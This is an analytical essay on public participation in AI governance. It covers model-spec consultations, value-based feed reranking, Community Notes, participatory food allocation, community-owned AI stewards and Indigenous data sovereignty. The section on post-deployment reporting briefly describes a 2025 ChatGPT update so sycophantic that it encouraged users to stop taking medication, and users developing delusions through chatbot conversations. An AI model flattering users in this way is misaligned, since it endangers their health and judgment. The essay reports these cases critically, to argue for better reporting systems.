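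Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that few people would object to any of the five values, but they often conflict. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases. A public consultation would have the same problem if it asked people whether they approve of honesty and care, because nearly everyone would say yes and the answers would provide almost no information. It would be more useful to describe a case where the two conflict and ask people which should give way.

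The revision addresses the gap between momentary preferences and aspirations. Under it, the model should consider how a user might respond to new information or a chance to think, for example before she sends an angry email. The model may raise this with her, but it must not treat its prediction of her eventual decision as one she has already made. This rules out the kind of extrapolation Yudkowsky proposed, at least for everyday requests.

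Mowshowitz contrasts the Model Spec's rules with Claude's constitution, which emphasises character and virtue. Participants can vote on rules one at a time, as they did in 2023. A description of character seems harder for a crowd to edit, because changing one trait affects how readers interpret the others.

### Who had control

The table compares the two projects at the points where someone could change what the public's input meant.

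| | Collective Constitutional AI | OpenAI's collective alignment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the questions? | Researchers wrote 21 opening statements and participants wrote the rest | OpenAI chose the prompts and models wrote the answers; participants could add criteria |
| Who interpreted the answers? | Researchers, who selected by votes, then merged and reworded by hand | A reasoning model in one method, a researcher in the other |
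| Who could refuse? | The researchers, by moderating statements and setting the cut-off | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
| Did anyone check the model's behaviour? | Yes, for bias, capability and raters' opinions, but not for each principle | Later, by scoring models on participants' criteria, but not for the effect of each edit |

Participants in the first project could propose almost any rule, but only for an experimental model. OpenAI's participants could influence a product with a huge number of users, but they could only react to cases the company had chosen, and the company could reject anything they asked for. Of the four points, the power to refuse probably matters most. A developer needs some power to refuse because participants can ask for something dangerous or illegal. But a company that also picks the questions and interprets the answers can avoid most conflicts without openly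 refusing anything.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing its refusals along with the data, because outsiders can check whether the company read the responses fairly.

### One default or many

Both projects aimed for a single set of defaults, the behaviour people get when they haven't asked for anything else. Cross-cluster approval is a good way to find rules that nearly everyone accepts, but it leaves out the issues on which the clusters disagree. The model still has to answer questions about those issues, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training, which the public did not discuss.

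In one of CoVal's prompts, a parent wants help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". Under the short guide, the answer should be neutral and free of personal opinions, but it should also affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. These criteria are difficult to combine, because a parent from a conservative religious community might want help explaining a belief that the affirmation contradicts, while many other families would find an answer without it hurtful. GPT-5's reply avoided the problem by leaving a blank where the family could fill in its own belief. It received full marks on both criteria, which seems generous.

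Separate defaults would help where communities differ sharply. Suppose 70% of people in a community of 900 want the model to behave in way A, but only 10% do in a community of 100. Making A the default for everyone satisfies 640 people, 630 in the first community and 10 in the second. Giving the second community its own default raises the total to 720. The overall gain is modest, but the number of satisfied people in the smaller community rises from 10 to 90.

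The other 280 people still don't get what they want, and 270 of them live in the larger community. Zhang and colleagues found that most disagreement about chatbots' answers was between people in the same country, so national defaults would leave most of it unresolved. Personal settings would help these people more, if they know the settings exist and can change them.

Local defaults also have considerable drawbacks. Repeating the 2023 process in 200 communities would require about 200,000 participants, and the developer would have to test each new model against 200 documents. The system would also need to know which community each user belongs to. If it guessed from location or language, a secular resident of a religious town would get the town's default, while asking users would mean collecting sensitive information. If local defaults covered questions of fact, neighbours on either side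 of a town boundary could receive different accounts of the same event.

The Model Spec separates hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults that developers and users can change. A council that runs its own chatbot counts as a developer, so it could write a page of local instructions instead of paying to train a model. Some defaults, including truthfulness and objectivity, can be changed only by an explicit instruction, so the chatbot shouldn't abandon them just because most residents share an opinion.

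The October revision also added a default to follow relevant social norms. A written page is still safer, because without one the model would have to work out the town's norms for itself, and Li and colleagues found that models learn unfamiliar norms mainly by breaking them. But whoever drafts the page gains some of the power that OpenAI has over the Model Spec. The council could limit that power by having residents vote on the exact wording, then asking the chatbot the same twenty questions before and after the change and publishing both sets of answers.

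## Recommendations in practice, from social feeds to local decisions

The council can publish its chatbot's answers before and after a change to the chatbot's instructions, but residents still won't know whether the town is better off. People may like a process even if it doesn't affect the recommendations, and new recommendations may not help anyone. Most studies of working systems measure how people reacted or how the recommendations changed, and few measure whether the community benefited.

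### Reranking a feed by values

Most large social feeds rank posts by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes and shares. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with one that showed the newest posts first. The engagement-based feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and its posts made readers feel worse about the other side.

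Value-based reranking takes the posts a platform has already picked for someone and changes their order:

1. **Score.** A language model scores how strongly each post expresses each value on a list.
2. **Weight.** The user gives each value a weight, positive if she wants to see more of it and negative if she wants to see less.
3. **Reorder.** A program multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each post, and puts the highest totals first.

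If r(i, v) is post i's score for value v, and w(v) is the weight of that value, then

total(i) = Σ w(v) × r(i, v)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 6, and the 22-year-old who hopes to join the council gives societal security a weight of 1, caring 0.5 and excitement −0.5. The report on the council's budget scores 3, 2 and 0 on these values, for a weighted total of 4. The video of the fight scores 2, 0 and 6, for a total of −1, so it drops below the report. The calculation doesn't account for whether the video is genuine unless accuracy is also one of the values scored.

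Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, tested this with 19 values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz arranges values in a circle, with compatible ones such as caring and tolerance close together and conflicting ones such as caring and achievement far apart. GPT-4o's scores for the posts were slightly closer to the average human rating than a single person's were.

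In the first experiment, 141 American users of X (formerly Twitter) filled in a questionnaire about their values. The researchers then showed each of them two versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one ranked by a value they held strongly, and asked which contained more of that value. Participants chose correctly 76.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Their accuracy was 90% for caring but no better than chance for avoiding upsetting other people (47%).

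Another 250 people set the weights themselves with sliders. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. This is a problem for people with complicated wishes, because describing those wishes more fully makes it harder to check that the feed has followed them.

Recognising a feed is also different from liking it or benefiting from it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found almost no correlation between the order of people's value-based feeds and X's order (0.06, where 1 means identical), and concluded that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see. But a random shuffle would also give a correlation near zero, so the figure shows little beyond the fact that the recommendations changed a lot.

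*Alexandria* (Kolluri, Su and colleagues, 2025) offers people a library of 78 values, combined from six sets that include Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a survey of what Reddit communities care about. Its browser extension reorders a person's X feed in five to ten seconds. Of 12 people who tried both the library and a single set, 10 preferred the library. One participant had complained that her usual feed could be "a time drain". Such tools might reduce this conflict between momentary preferences and aspirations, but the study didn't test whether they do.

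In a larger experiment with 257 people, the weight people gave to "equality" depended on which other values were available. People who had only a short list containing it gave it an average weight of 0.50, while people with the whole library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise values, such as "broadminded". A council that offered residents six sliders could therefore mistake the nearest available match for a value they cared deeply about.

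Even in their full library, Kolluri and colleagues had to leave out values that no single post can express, such as diversity of content. A town that wants every neighbourhood to get a fair share of attention has to check the whole feed, because scoring posts one at a time can't show whether one district fills all the top places.

### A feed with less hostility

The best evidence that reranking affects people comes from an experiment in which researchers chose the value. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity, such as support for undemocratic practices or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and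 flagged posts with at least four.

The experiment lasted ten days, and the researchers left everyone's feed alone for the first three. After that, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feeds of some participants and added extra flagged posts to the feeds of others. Two control groups kept their normal feeds. At the end, participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Compared with the controls, those who saw fewer flagged posts were 2.11 degrees warmer, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder.

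Two degrees is a small change on a hundred-point scale, and the true gain from seeing fewer flagged posts could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American polarisation, which makes it sound larger than it is. The final survey took place the day after the experiment, so nobody knows how long the warmth lasted. People who saw fewer flagged posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

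Still, this experiment measured a benefit from changing recommendations, which the other feed studies did not. A platform could probably also make the change without losing much engagement, because the experiment found no significant difference in likes, reposts or time spent on X, though a larger study might find a small one.

It is less clear whether people would approve, because about three-quarters said the extension had made no difference to their experience. According to Northeastern University, Chenyan Jia and the other researchers removed no posts, partly out of concern about censorship. But few people will scroll far enough to find a post that has moved a long way down. Some people also sincerely oppose cooperation between parties, so a council that copied this method for a town feed should say publicly what it moves down and let residents turn the setting off.

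A single feed for the whole town would need one set of weights, and residents would disagree about those as they do about the empty site. Averaging everyone's sliders would still treat the community as a collection of separate readers. IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2023) describes a project in Toronto that starts from the relationships between people. Researchers were working with housing groups, community leaders and nurses in the city's Black community on a recommender intended to improve access to food. An earlier app in the same field had revealed a ring of "aunties" who each supported a group of people and one another. In such a network, a few people can become overloaded and others isolated. A recommender could respond by sending the next request to a less busy volunteer, even if the person asking would have picked the usual one. The project was still being designed, so it has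 no results to compare with the feed experiments.

### Bridging-based ranking and Community Notes

*Bridging-based ranking* favours content that people on different sides of a divide approve of. X uses it in Community Notes, where users write short notes on posts they consider misleading and rate each other's notes as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if it scores well enough. X, then called Twitter, began testing the system in 2021 under the name Birdwatch, and Meta adopted X's algorithm for Facebook, Instagram and Threads in 2025.

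Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the method, which is called matrix factorisation. It starts from a large table of raters and notes, most of it empty, and finds a few numbers for each rater and each note that reproduce the known ratings as closely as possible. The predicted rating of note n by user u is

rating(u, n) = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful.
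- i_u is how generous this rater is.
- f_u and f_n are the rater's and the note's positions on a line of viewpoints. Their product is positive if both are on the same side and negative if they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is how helpful the note is after the other terms have explained what they can. This is the note's score.

The program works out where people fall between left and right from their ratings alone. It can do this because people who share a viewpoint tend to like the same notes.

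A small example shows why approval from both sides raises a note's score. Suppose μ is 0.2, all raters are equally generous (i_u = 0), and half of them are at +1 on the line and half at −1. A rating of 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful. If everyone rates a note 1, the equation fits with f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.8. If the +1 side rates it 1 and the −1 side rates it 0, the equation fits with f_n = 0.5 and i_n = 0.3, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. The second note's i_n is lower because viewpoint explains much of its support.

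Now suppose that 90 of the 100 raters are on the side that likes the second note. Its approval rises to 90%, above the 84% that an early Birdwatch rule required. But the same numbers still fit every rating, so its score stays at 0.3, which means a large group can't get a note accepted by outnumbering its opponents.

Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, gives the current thresholds. A note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a viewpoint between −0.5 and 0.5, and it must pass some further checks. The program also penalises large values, which has roughly the same effect as giving every note nine extra ratings of zero at the start. If k people have rated a note, and their ratings are on average r̄ above what the other terms predict, then

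i_n = r̄ × k / (k + 8.97)

With r̄ = 0.6, a note scores 0.32 after 10 ratings and reaches 0.40 only after 18. This protects X from publishing a note because of a few lucky or coordinated ratings, but it also delays good notes.

X's system places viewpoints on a single line. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X uses only one dimension to avoid overfitting, or mistaking noise for a pattern, and expects to add more as its data grow. A town might be divided over whether to build housing or a park, and also between tenants and owners. If the line captured only the first dispute, a note that owners on both sides of it liked could appear to have broad support even though tenants hated it.

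### What the notes achieve, and how late they arrive

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) followed 40,078 posts from spring 2023 for which someone had proposed a note. X displayed notes on 6,757 of them. The study compared each of these with a blend of posts that never had a note displayed but had spread in the same way up to the point when the note appeared.

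| Measure | Change after the note appeared | Change over the post's whole life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

The columns differ because the notes arrived after most of the spreading had happened. Laprevotte reports that notes now appear an average of 26 hours after the post. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) found a median of 15.3 hours and an average of 65.7, so a minority of notes must take much longer than the rest.

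X publishes only about 9% of notes, and Meta has reported 6% for its own version. Some of the rest deserve to fail, but Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every requirement except the minimum score and found that a third had good enough ratings but too few of them. Many will never get more, since 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

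The shortage of raters is getting worse. Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026) reports that submissions rose by 59% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while ratings per note fell by 35%. AI can write notes far faster than people can judge them. X could have AI do the rating too, but then the score would no longer show that people on both sides had approved.

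Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for several notes that X has already published. The rule compares eight measures, including the support and opposition from each side. In a replay of 857,256 notes, it published three-quarters of the notes that X had published, plus 35,945 others. Outside raters judged these extra notes about as good as the ones that only X had published. When both systems published a note, the rule was typically 0.9 hours faster, a small gain compared with the average delay of 26 hours. The extra notes are therefore probably the greater benefit.

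Community Notes seem to help readers. In experiments by Wojcik and colleagues, notes improved people's understanding of misleading posts and made people less likely to share those posts. The wider effects are mixed. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), a review of the system's first four years, reports that displayed notes increase anger in replies by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%. Some of that anger may be a fair response to being misled.

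People who write misleading posts don't seem to change their behavior after a community note corrects them. Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026), in *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, tracked 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, or over a matching period if no note appeared. They found no overall change in how much the accounts posted or how much of it was misleading. The quarter of accounts that had been most misleading posted 10.2% more after a correction. Weaker evidence suggests that these accounts also produced more misleading posts.

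For a town, the larger drawback is that bridging hides information that only one side finds helpful, even if it is true. A tenants' report of damp in their flats will score badly if owners rate it as unhelpful. Bridging is a reasonable way to decide which notes carry a platform's authority, but a council that used it to decide which complaints to read would miss many of those it most needs to see.

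### WeBuildAI and the food deliveries

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) let the people involved in a local service design its recommendations. The service, 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food, which volunteers drive to organisations such as food pantries. For every donation, someone has to choose among hundreds of possible recipients. According to *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), the plan was to give a vote to a few dozen volunteers, employees, and representatives of the organisations that give and receive the food.

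Participants could not meet to discuss every food donation, so each built a model of their own views to vote on their behalf. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) explains that each model ranks the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings into one.

Suppose a bakery has 40 loaves to give to a nearby pantry, a shelter across the city or a youth club that has received nothing for a month. Four models each rank the three organizations, giving two points to first place and one to second.

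| Model built by | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A donor | Pantry | Shelter | Club |
| A volunteer driver | Pantry | Club | Shelter |
| A recipient organisation | Club | Shelter | Pantry |
| A member of staff | Club | Shelter | Pantry |

The club wins with five points, against four for the pantry and three for the shelter. If two more drivers with the same views join, the pantry wins by eight points to seven. Who participates therefore affects where the food goes, even if each model represents its maker faithfully. The people who would eat the food took part only through the organisations that serve them.

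According to the summary of *WeBuildAI*, participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. Lee and colleagues also report that participation made the procedure and the resulting distribution of food fairer. Participants learned more about how algorithms make decisions, and the work exposed inconsistencies in how the organisation had been choosing recipients. Finding these inconsistencies may be the most useful result, since staff could act on them even if they never used the voting models.

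People liked the process, and the recommendations changed. A fairer distribution among organisations is a good sign that the community benefited, but it doesn't show that fewer people went hungry. Also, the people who expressed confidence in the system had built their own models. Staff at a pantry that had no part in the project and then received fewer deliveries might trust the system much less.

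The research also influenced later software. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution* credits the partnership with identifying the factors that matter in choosing a recipient, such as opening hours, storage, distance and how long a nonprofit has gone without a donation. The organization's *People Over Algorithms* describes a feature that uses factors like these to suggest recipients, while people keep control of the important decisions.

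An algorithm can also improve allocations without using models that vote. Stanford University (2026) describes one that offers donated food to several agencies at once, gives them 45 minutes to reply, and uses a fixed estimate of each agency's need. In simulations, it greatly reduced food loss and gave agencies fairer shares. Feeding America, a national network of food banks, adopted some of the recommendations, including a shorter time between offers. To show that participation itself improves allocations, researchers would have to compare a system like WeBuildAI with a well-designed algorithm of this kind. Participation could still be worthwhile if the two did equally well, because the people affected would have helped decide what "fair" meant.

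### Kidneys, without an AI mediator

The reform of kidney allocation in the United States is an example of a community debating a formula for years. Donated kidneys are scarce, so a scoring system is used to decide who is offered one. In the early 2000s, people disagreed about how to weigh a patient's waiting time against the years of life a transplant was expected to add. Giving weight to added years increases the years of life gained from each kidney, but it puts older patients at a disadvantage, including those who have looked after their health. Critics also asked whether the system recognised urgent cases and treated demographic groups fairly.

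Patients, doctors and advocates debated these trade-offs over many rounds of public consultation. The resulting formula weighs ten variables. Doctors and patient groups widely praised it, and David Robinson, a scholar who wrote a history of the reform, credits it with improving health for more people and allocating organs more fairly.

The kidney reform therefore has some evidence for all three results, which is rare. Public consultation and better medical knowledge both went into the same formula, so it is harder to say how much each contributed to the health gain. The reform also took more than a decade, while patients waited under the old rules.

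AI could shorten parts of such a process by summarising thousands of comments or showing how a proposed formula would treat different patients. But people spent some of the time hearing objections and changing their proposals, and faster summaries won't make anyone accept a loss sooner. A council deciding on parking rules could probably save months by using AI this way, but it would be unwise to treat all of the delay in decisions about who gets an organ as waste.

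### Tracing a consultation to a decision

Outsiders can seldom trace a participant's contribution to a decision in recent AI-assisted consultations. OpenAI's 2025 survey is one of the easier ones to trace, but the decision concerned the company's own product, and OpenAI didn't measure whether users were better off.

*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) comes closer to a local decision. It describes how citizens can divide a budget among projects with an algorithm much simpler than a language model. It builds on the Method of Equal Shares, which gives every voter an equal part of the budget and funds a project if its supporters can pay for it together. In this version, a committee of citizens first agrees on the kinds of impact it wants projects to have, and each kind of impact then gets its own virtual budget.

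In a simplified case, the town has €10,000 for small projects. It gives each of its 100 residents €50 to allocate and sets aside €2,500 for each of two values the committee has named, nature and young people. A pond costs €4,300 and has 40 supporters. They contribute €2,000, and the nature budget pays the other €2,300. If the committee had named no values and the town had divided all the money among residents, the same 40 people would have had only €4,000, which is €300 too little.

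Afterwards, a receipt for each participant and each value shows how the algorithm spent their share. A resident whose project lost can see where her money went and dispute a specific step. The receipts are very good evidence that public input changed the recommendation. They don't show that the pond was a good idea. To learn that, the town would have to check a year later whether anyone visits it.

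### Stewards a community can switch off

Residents can inspect a receipt, but they usually can't inspect or replace the system that produced it. In *6-Pack of Care*, Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, and Caroline Green, a researcher at the University of Oxford, propose giving communities that power. They want many small AI systems, each serving a single place or group, such as a school, a union or a neighbourhood, instead of one that governs everybody. They call such a system a *Kami*, after the Japanese word for a spirit of a place. The community would own its Kami and could inspect it, correct it and switch it off.

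Six principles, drawn from the ethics of care, are supposed to govern each one:

- **Attentiveness:** it notices what the people closest to a problem see and institutions miss.
- **Responsibility:** a named party answers for it, with known consequences for failure.
- **Competence:** people audit whether it works, and it can fail safely.
- **Responsiveness:** those affected can challenge a result and force a repair.
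- **Solidarity:** the systems around it reward cooperation and let people leave.
- **Symbiosis:** it stays local and limited, and it can come to an end.

Tang and Green set a useful test for their own list of principles. A principle counts only if it changes who can object, who has to answer, what the system records or what happens after a failure. In the town, a Kami for the empty site could keep the record of residents' comments, answer questions about the plans and log every correction. The council could set it to expire when building starts, so that it doesn't take on other decisions unnoticed.

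A system that handles one site is easier to check than a general adviser. Tang and Green also offer instructions for running one on a laptop, which would keep residents' comments off a company's servers. But the model inside it would usually still come from a large developer and have that developer's defaults. Tang and Green accept that their approach complements work on aligning the most powerful models and can't replace it.

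Tang and Green acknowledge that keeping a system local doesn't prove that the community controls it. If the council's clerk has the only password, the clerk controls the Kami. A majority with the power to switch it off could do so on the day it publishes the tenants' complaints. The town could require a public reason and a week's notice for any non-emergency shutdown, and keep a copy of the records where the council can't delete them.

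Their main real-world example is Taiwan, which used a public assembly to work out a response to scam advertisements made with AI. That example supports consulting people about AI, but it did not test a Kami. Tang also publishes written replies to 266 questions gathered from 18 audiences, so each person can trace her question to an answer, though not to a decision. A fair trial would give Kamis to some neighbourhoods and ordinary council websites to others. After a year, it would compare how residents rated them, which council decisions changed as a result, and whether problems such as damp flats were fixed.

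## Who counts as the community, and what limits apply

People in a neighbourhood that owns its Kami could still disagree about who counts as part of the neighbourhood. So far, every count in the town has included only its 100 residents. But a family in the next town that is waiting for a flat has more at stake in the empty site than a resident who never walks past it, and so does a mechanic who would commute to one of the workshops. Someone decides whether to ask them before any survey is run or voting rule is applied.

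### Five ways to draw the boundary

| Boundary | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users | People who already use the chatbot or feed | People it affects who never open it, and people who gave up on it |
| Residents | Everyone with an address in the town | Commuters, and people who can't afford to live there |
| Everyone affected | In principle, anyone with something at stake | People whose stake nobody noticed |
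| Randomly selected citizens | A cross-section with time to study the question | Small groups, by chance, and people who decline |
| Whoever chooses to report | People with a problem who think reporting is worthwhile | People who don't know the system caused their problem, or expect no answer |

Users are the easiest group to study because they leave records. *Who is the public?* (Dai, 2026) draws on posts from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where people describe what they use it for. Records like these reflect real use, but they don't show why someone asked a question or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people affected by a system they don't use themselves, such as a tenant whose landlord uses AI to screen applicants.

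Researchers can ask paid participants follow-up questions, but these people may not represent the public either. Dai notes that a typical academic study pays up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states. Dai would trust polls only for rough judgements, to about one significant figure. Even a rough poll can show a developer that its users and the public hold opposite views. At a workshop Dai ran in August 2026, Emma Pierson showed polling in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative.

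Residence is the natural boundary for a council, though research on it is recent. *Making good* (O'Keeffe, 2025) examined how place and community affect what people in the UK expect of AI, and the Ada Lovelace Institute knew of no earlier study that had.

Including everyone affected is fairer in principle. Young (2025), in *Participatory AI?*, argues for starting with the people most affected. But who is affected depends on which options are being considered. For example, a mechanic has a stake if the council is considering workshops but not if it has already ruled them out, so ruling out options first also reduces the number of people who count as affected. The council could publish its list of affected groups while every option is still open and let anyone it has left out ask to join.

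Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for community assemblies on AI, wants everyone affected to inform a community's decisions. Drawing an assembly by lot wouldn't guarantee that. If a town of 100 residents picks 20 at random, a group of five, such as tenants over 65, will have nobody in the assembly 32% of the time, and a group of nine, such as residents in wheelchairs, will have nobody 12% of the time. The town council can reserve seats for these groups, but then somebody has to choose which groups get them.

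The last option lets people select themselves. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose that people who deal with an AI system report problems to an organisation, which looks for patterns in the reports and acts on them. Something like this happened informally in April 2025, when an update made ChatGPT so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained online, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later.

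That problem was easy to turn into a funny or alarming post. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversations with ChatGPT, and no comparable response followed. Dai and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it is harder to see on Reddit than on Twitter that many people have the same problem, though they accept that the delusions were harder to fix. The example is also a good reason to accept reports from non-users, since someone who believes a chatbot has chosen him for a mission is unlikely to report it, but his partner might.

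Counting reports can mislead when some groups report problems less often than others. Suppose the council's repairs chatbot wrongly closes requests from 20 tenants and five owners. Only two of the tenants complain, because most expect nothing to come of it, but four of the owners do, so the council concludes that owners have the bigger problem. It could correct this by checking a random sample of closed requests, including those nobody complained about. Breaking reports down by group also helps show who is most affected. A heart inflammation linked to COVID-19 vaccines was initially discussed as a general risk, and later analysis of an American reporting system helped show that it was concentrated in younger men.

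No single definition of the community suits every purpose. For the empty site, the council could reasonably give residents the vote, invite evidence from people outside the town who have a stake, and keep a reporting line open after the building goes up.

### Who may speak for a group

Once the council has drawn the boundary, some people inside it will be easier to hear than others. LaCroix treats much of this difference in power as unequal information. The people who build, run or profit from a system know how it works, while many of those it affects can't inspect it or challenge its decisions. A residents' association has the same problem on a smaller scale when only its chair has read the planning documents.

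A survey taken in such a place measures the effects of power along with people's views. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, borrow the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that some positions in a profession or institution carry more authority to say what counts as knowledge. They suggest that a system should record which position each view comes from and weight views by expertise and fairness as well as by how common they are. Recording positions seems clearly useful. As in voting, weighting gives power to whoever sets the weights, so the council would at least have to publish them.

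Ratto and colleagues also distinguish a role from a demographic profile. Their AI agent that represents a role has stated duties, a limited field, particular kinds of evidence it may use, and conditions under which it must hand a question back. Similar terms would be good for human spokespeople too. For example, the head of a tenants' group might have a mandate to speak for tenants about repairs but not about the park. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Decision Subject Representative Program for AI Systems* (2026) proposes formal representatives for people subject to AI decisions, modelled on public engagement in drug development.

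A representative can still misrepresent a member. Suppose the tenants' group backs housing, but one tenant wants the park because her son has nowhere to play. She shouldn't have to leave the group to say so. The council could attach dissenting statements to every group submission, let members file them without going through the chair, and name an official who must reply. Tenants might also want to meet by themselves before the public meeting, where the homeowners tend to talk over them. Political theorists call a group that forms this way a *counterpublic*. Dai and colleagues leave open whether reporting systems would strengthen such groups or only add their members' complaints to everyone else's.

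### Varied answers and a real say

An AI system can describe every group's view accurately without giving any group influence over how the system works. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, in which a system produces or reflects diverse answers, from *procedural pluralism*, in which the people affected have authority over the questions, categories, evidence and revisions. The three kinds of pluralism that Sorensen and colleagues define all concern a model's answers, so a model could achieve all three while framing its answers in terms the community never accepted.

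Those terms can do damage even when every answer is accurate. If builders found old graves on the empty site, a planning system might record "heritage constraint, 0.2 hectares". A family whose ancestors lie there could correct the area, but the form would have no field for an obligation to the dead. Mushkani's name for this loss is *ontological flattening*. An ontology, in this sense, is a system's working list of what exists and what can count as evidence. Flattening requires four things:

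1. The original idea is contested or depends on its context or history.
2. The system fixes it as a narrow category, measure or target.
3. Disagreement and uncertainty disappear or get treated as noise.
4. The people affected can't challenge the category itself.

Any system has to simplify, so simplifying doesn't always count as flattening. Mushkani accepts a simplification if its purpose is limited, the reason for it is documented, dissent is recorded, and people have a way to change it.

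Mushkani's main examples come from projects on public space. In one, 30 community organisations took part over two years and produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Participants then compared pairs of generated images 37,710 times, and the researchers trained an image model on the majority's choices. People preferred the trained model's images to the original model's more often than the reverse, but they also frequently judged two images equal. Some may have seen a fair trade-off, while others may have thought a picture couldn't show what mattered. Training only on which image won discards this difference.

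A second project had 12 people rate 60 locations for inclusivity, then applied a model trained on those ratings to about 45,000 street images. Participants connected inclusivity with acceptance and belonging, which a photograph rarely shows, so the model could give high scores to streets that look attractive. A map of its scores could also stigmatise a neighbourhood. Mushkani chose these cases from his own related projects to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common it is.

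Residents can have more or less say. The table applies Mushkani's distinctions to a map of "safe" streets that the council might commission.

| Kind of say | What residents could do |
| --- | --- |
| Consultation | Comment on the map |
| Co-design | Help to define "safe" |
| Delegated authority | Decide a specific matter, such as how detailed the map is |
| Veto or pause | Stop publication under agreed conditions |
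| Appeal | Require a named official to answer an objection |
| Binding review | Hold up publication until a review is complete |

Even a successful workshop is, on its own, evidence only that people were consulted. Giving "the community" a veto again raises the question of who speaks for it, because homeowners could use the veto to suppress a map that shows where tenants feel unsafe.

### What control over data changes

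Indigenous data governance goes further than any of the consultations described so far, because it starts from a community's right to decide whether a system may use its data at all. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles in 2019. *IKTRACE* (2026) lists them as collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Authority to control makes the greatest practical difference, because a company could believe it had satisfied the other three without giving up any decisions.

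In the best-known case, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori, over ten days in 2018, according to *Power to the People?* (2022). Te Hiku Media, a tribal radio station, ran the project. Companies offered to buy the recordings, but Te Hiku refused and wrote its own licence to govern their use, named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Its supporters feared that sharing the data would let businesses with no connection to the language shape its future. They held that Māori must carry out any project using Māori data and benefit from it directly.

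The licence lets Māori speakers decide whether a product that uses the recordings should exist, who profits from it, and what else a company does with their voices. If a company had taken the recordings and then consulted the speakers about its product, they could have corrected its pronunciation and asked for more dialects, but they couldn't have made those decisions.

*It's how you do things that matters* (2024) finds a continuing tension in such principles between keeping authority over language data and taking part in technology that could help revive a language. A community that refuses every outside offer has to find its own engineers and money, and its speech tools may arrive later or work less well. The community can choose to accept this, though younger members who want the tools now may disagree with the elders who refuse.

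Licences are harder to enforce than to write, partly because deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. *IKTRACE* reports that the Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which covers a family of Indigenous languages in North America, forbids unauthorised data mining and once demanded that AI repositories delete material someone had improperly extracted.

The town can't simply borrow this authority. *Socially Responsible Data for Large Multilingual Language Models* (2024) describes Māori data sovereignty as holding anyone who uses Māori data to Māori standards and laws instead of the colonial government's. New Zealand's legal system partly recognises those standards. *Tackling Bias in Pre-trained Language Models* (2023) cites obligations under the country's founding treaty, Te Tiriti o Waitangi, and a Supreme Court finding that tikanga Māori (Māori customary law) is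 part of the common law. A neighbours' forum has no treaty and no history of having its language suppressed, but it can still copy the practical part of Māori data sovereignty by limiting the use of residents' comments to a set purpose and period. A company given the comments to help plan the site then couldn't later use them to train a tenant-screening program.

### Participation without power

A serious criticism of public participation in AI is that it can make a decision look legitimate without changing who makes it. A company can consult the public, do what it had already planned, and then cite the consultation. Any exercise in which the organiser keeps the right to refuse what participants propose, as OpenAI did, is open to this criticism. Data & Society (2023) defines public participation as including decision-making power for the people most likely to be affected, a standard many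 consultations don't meet.

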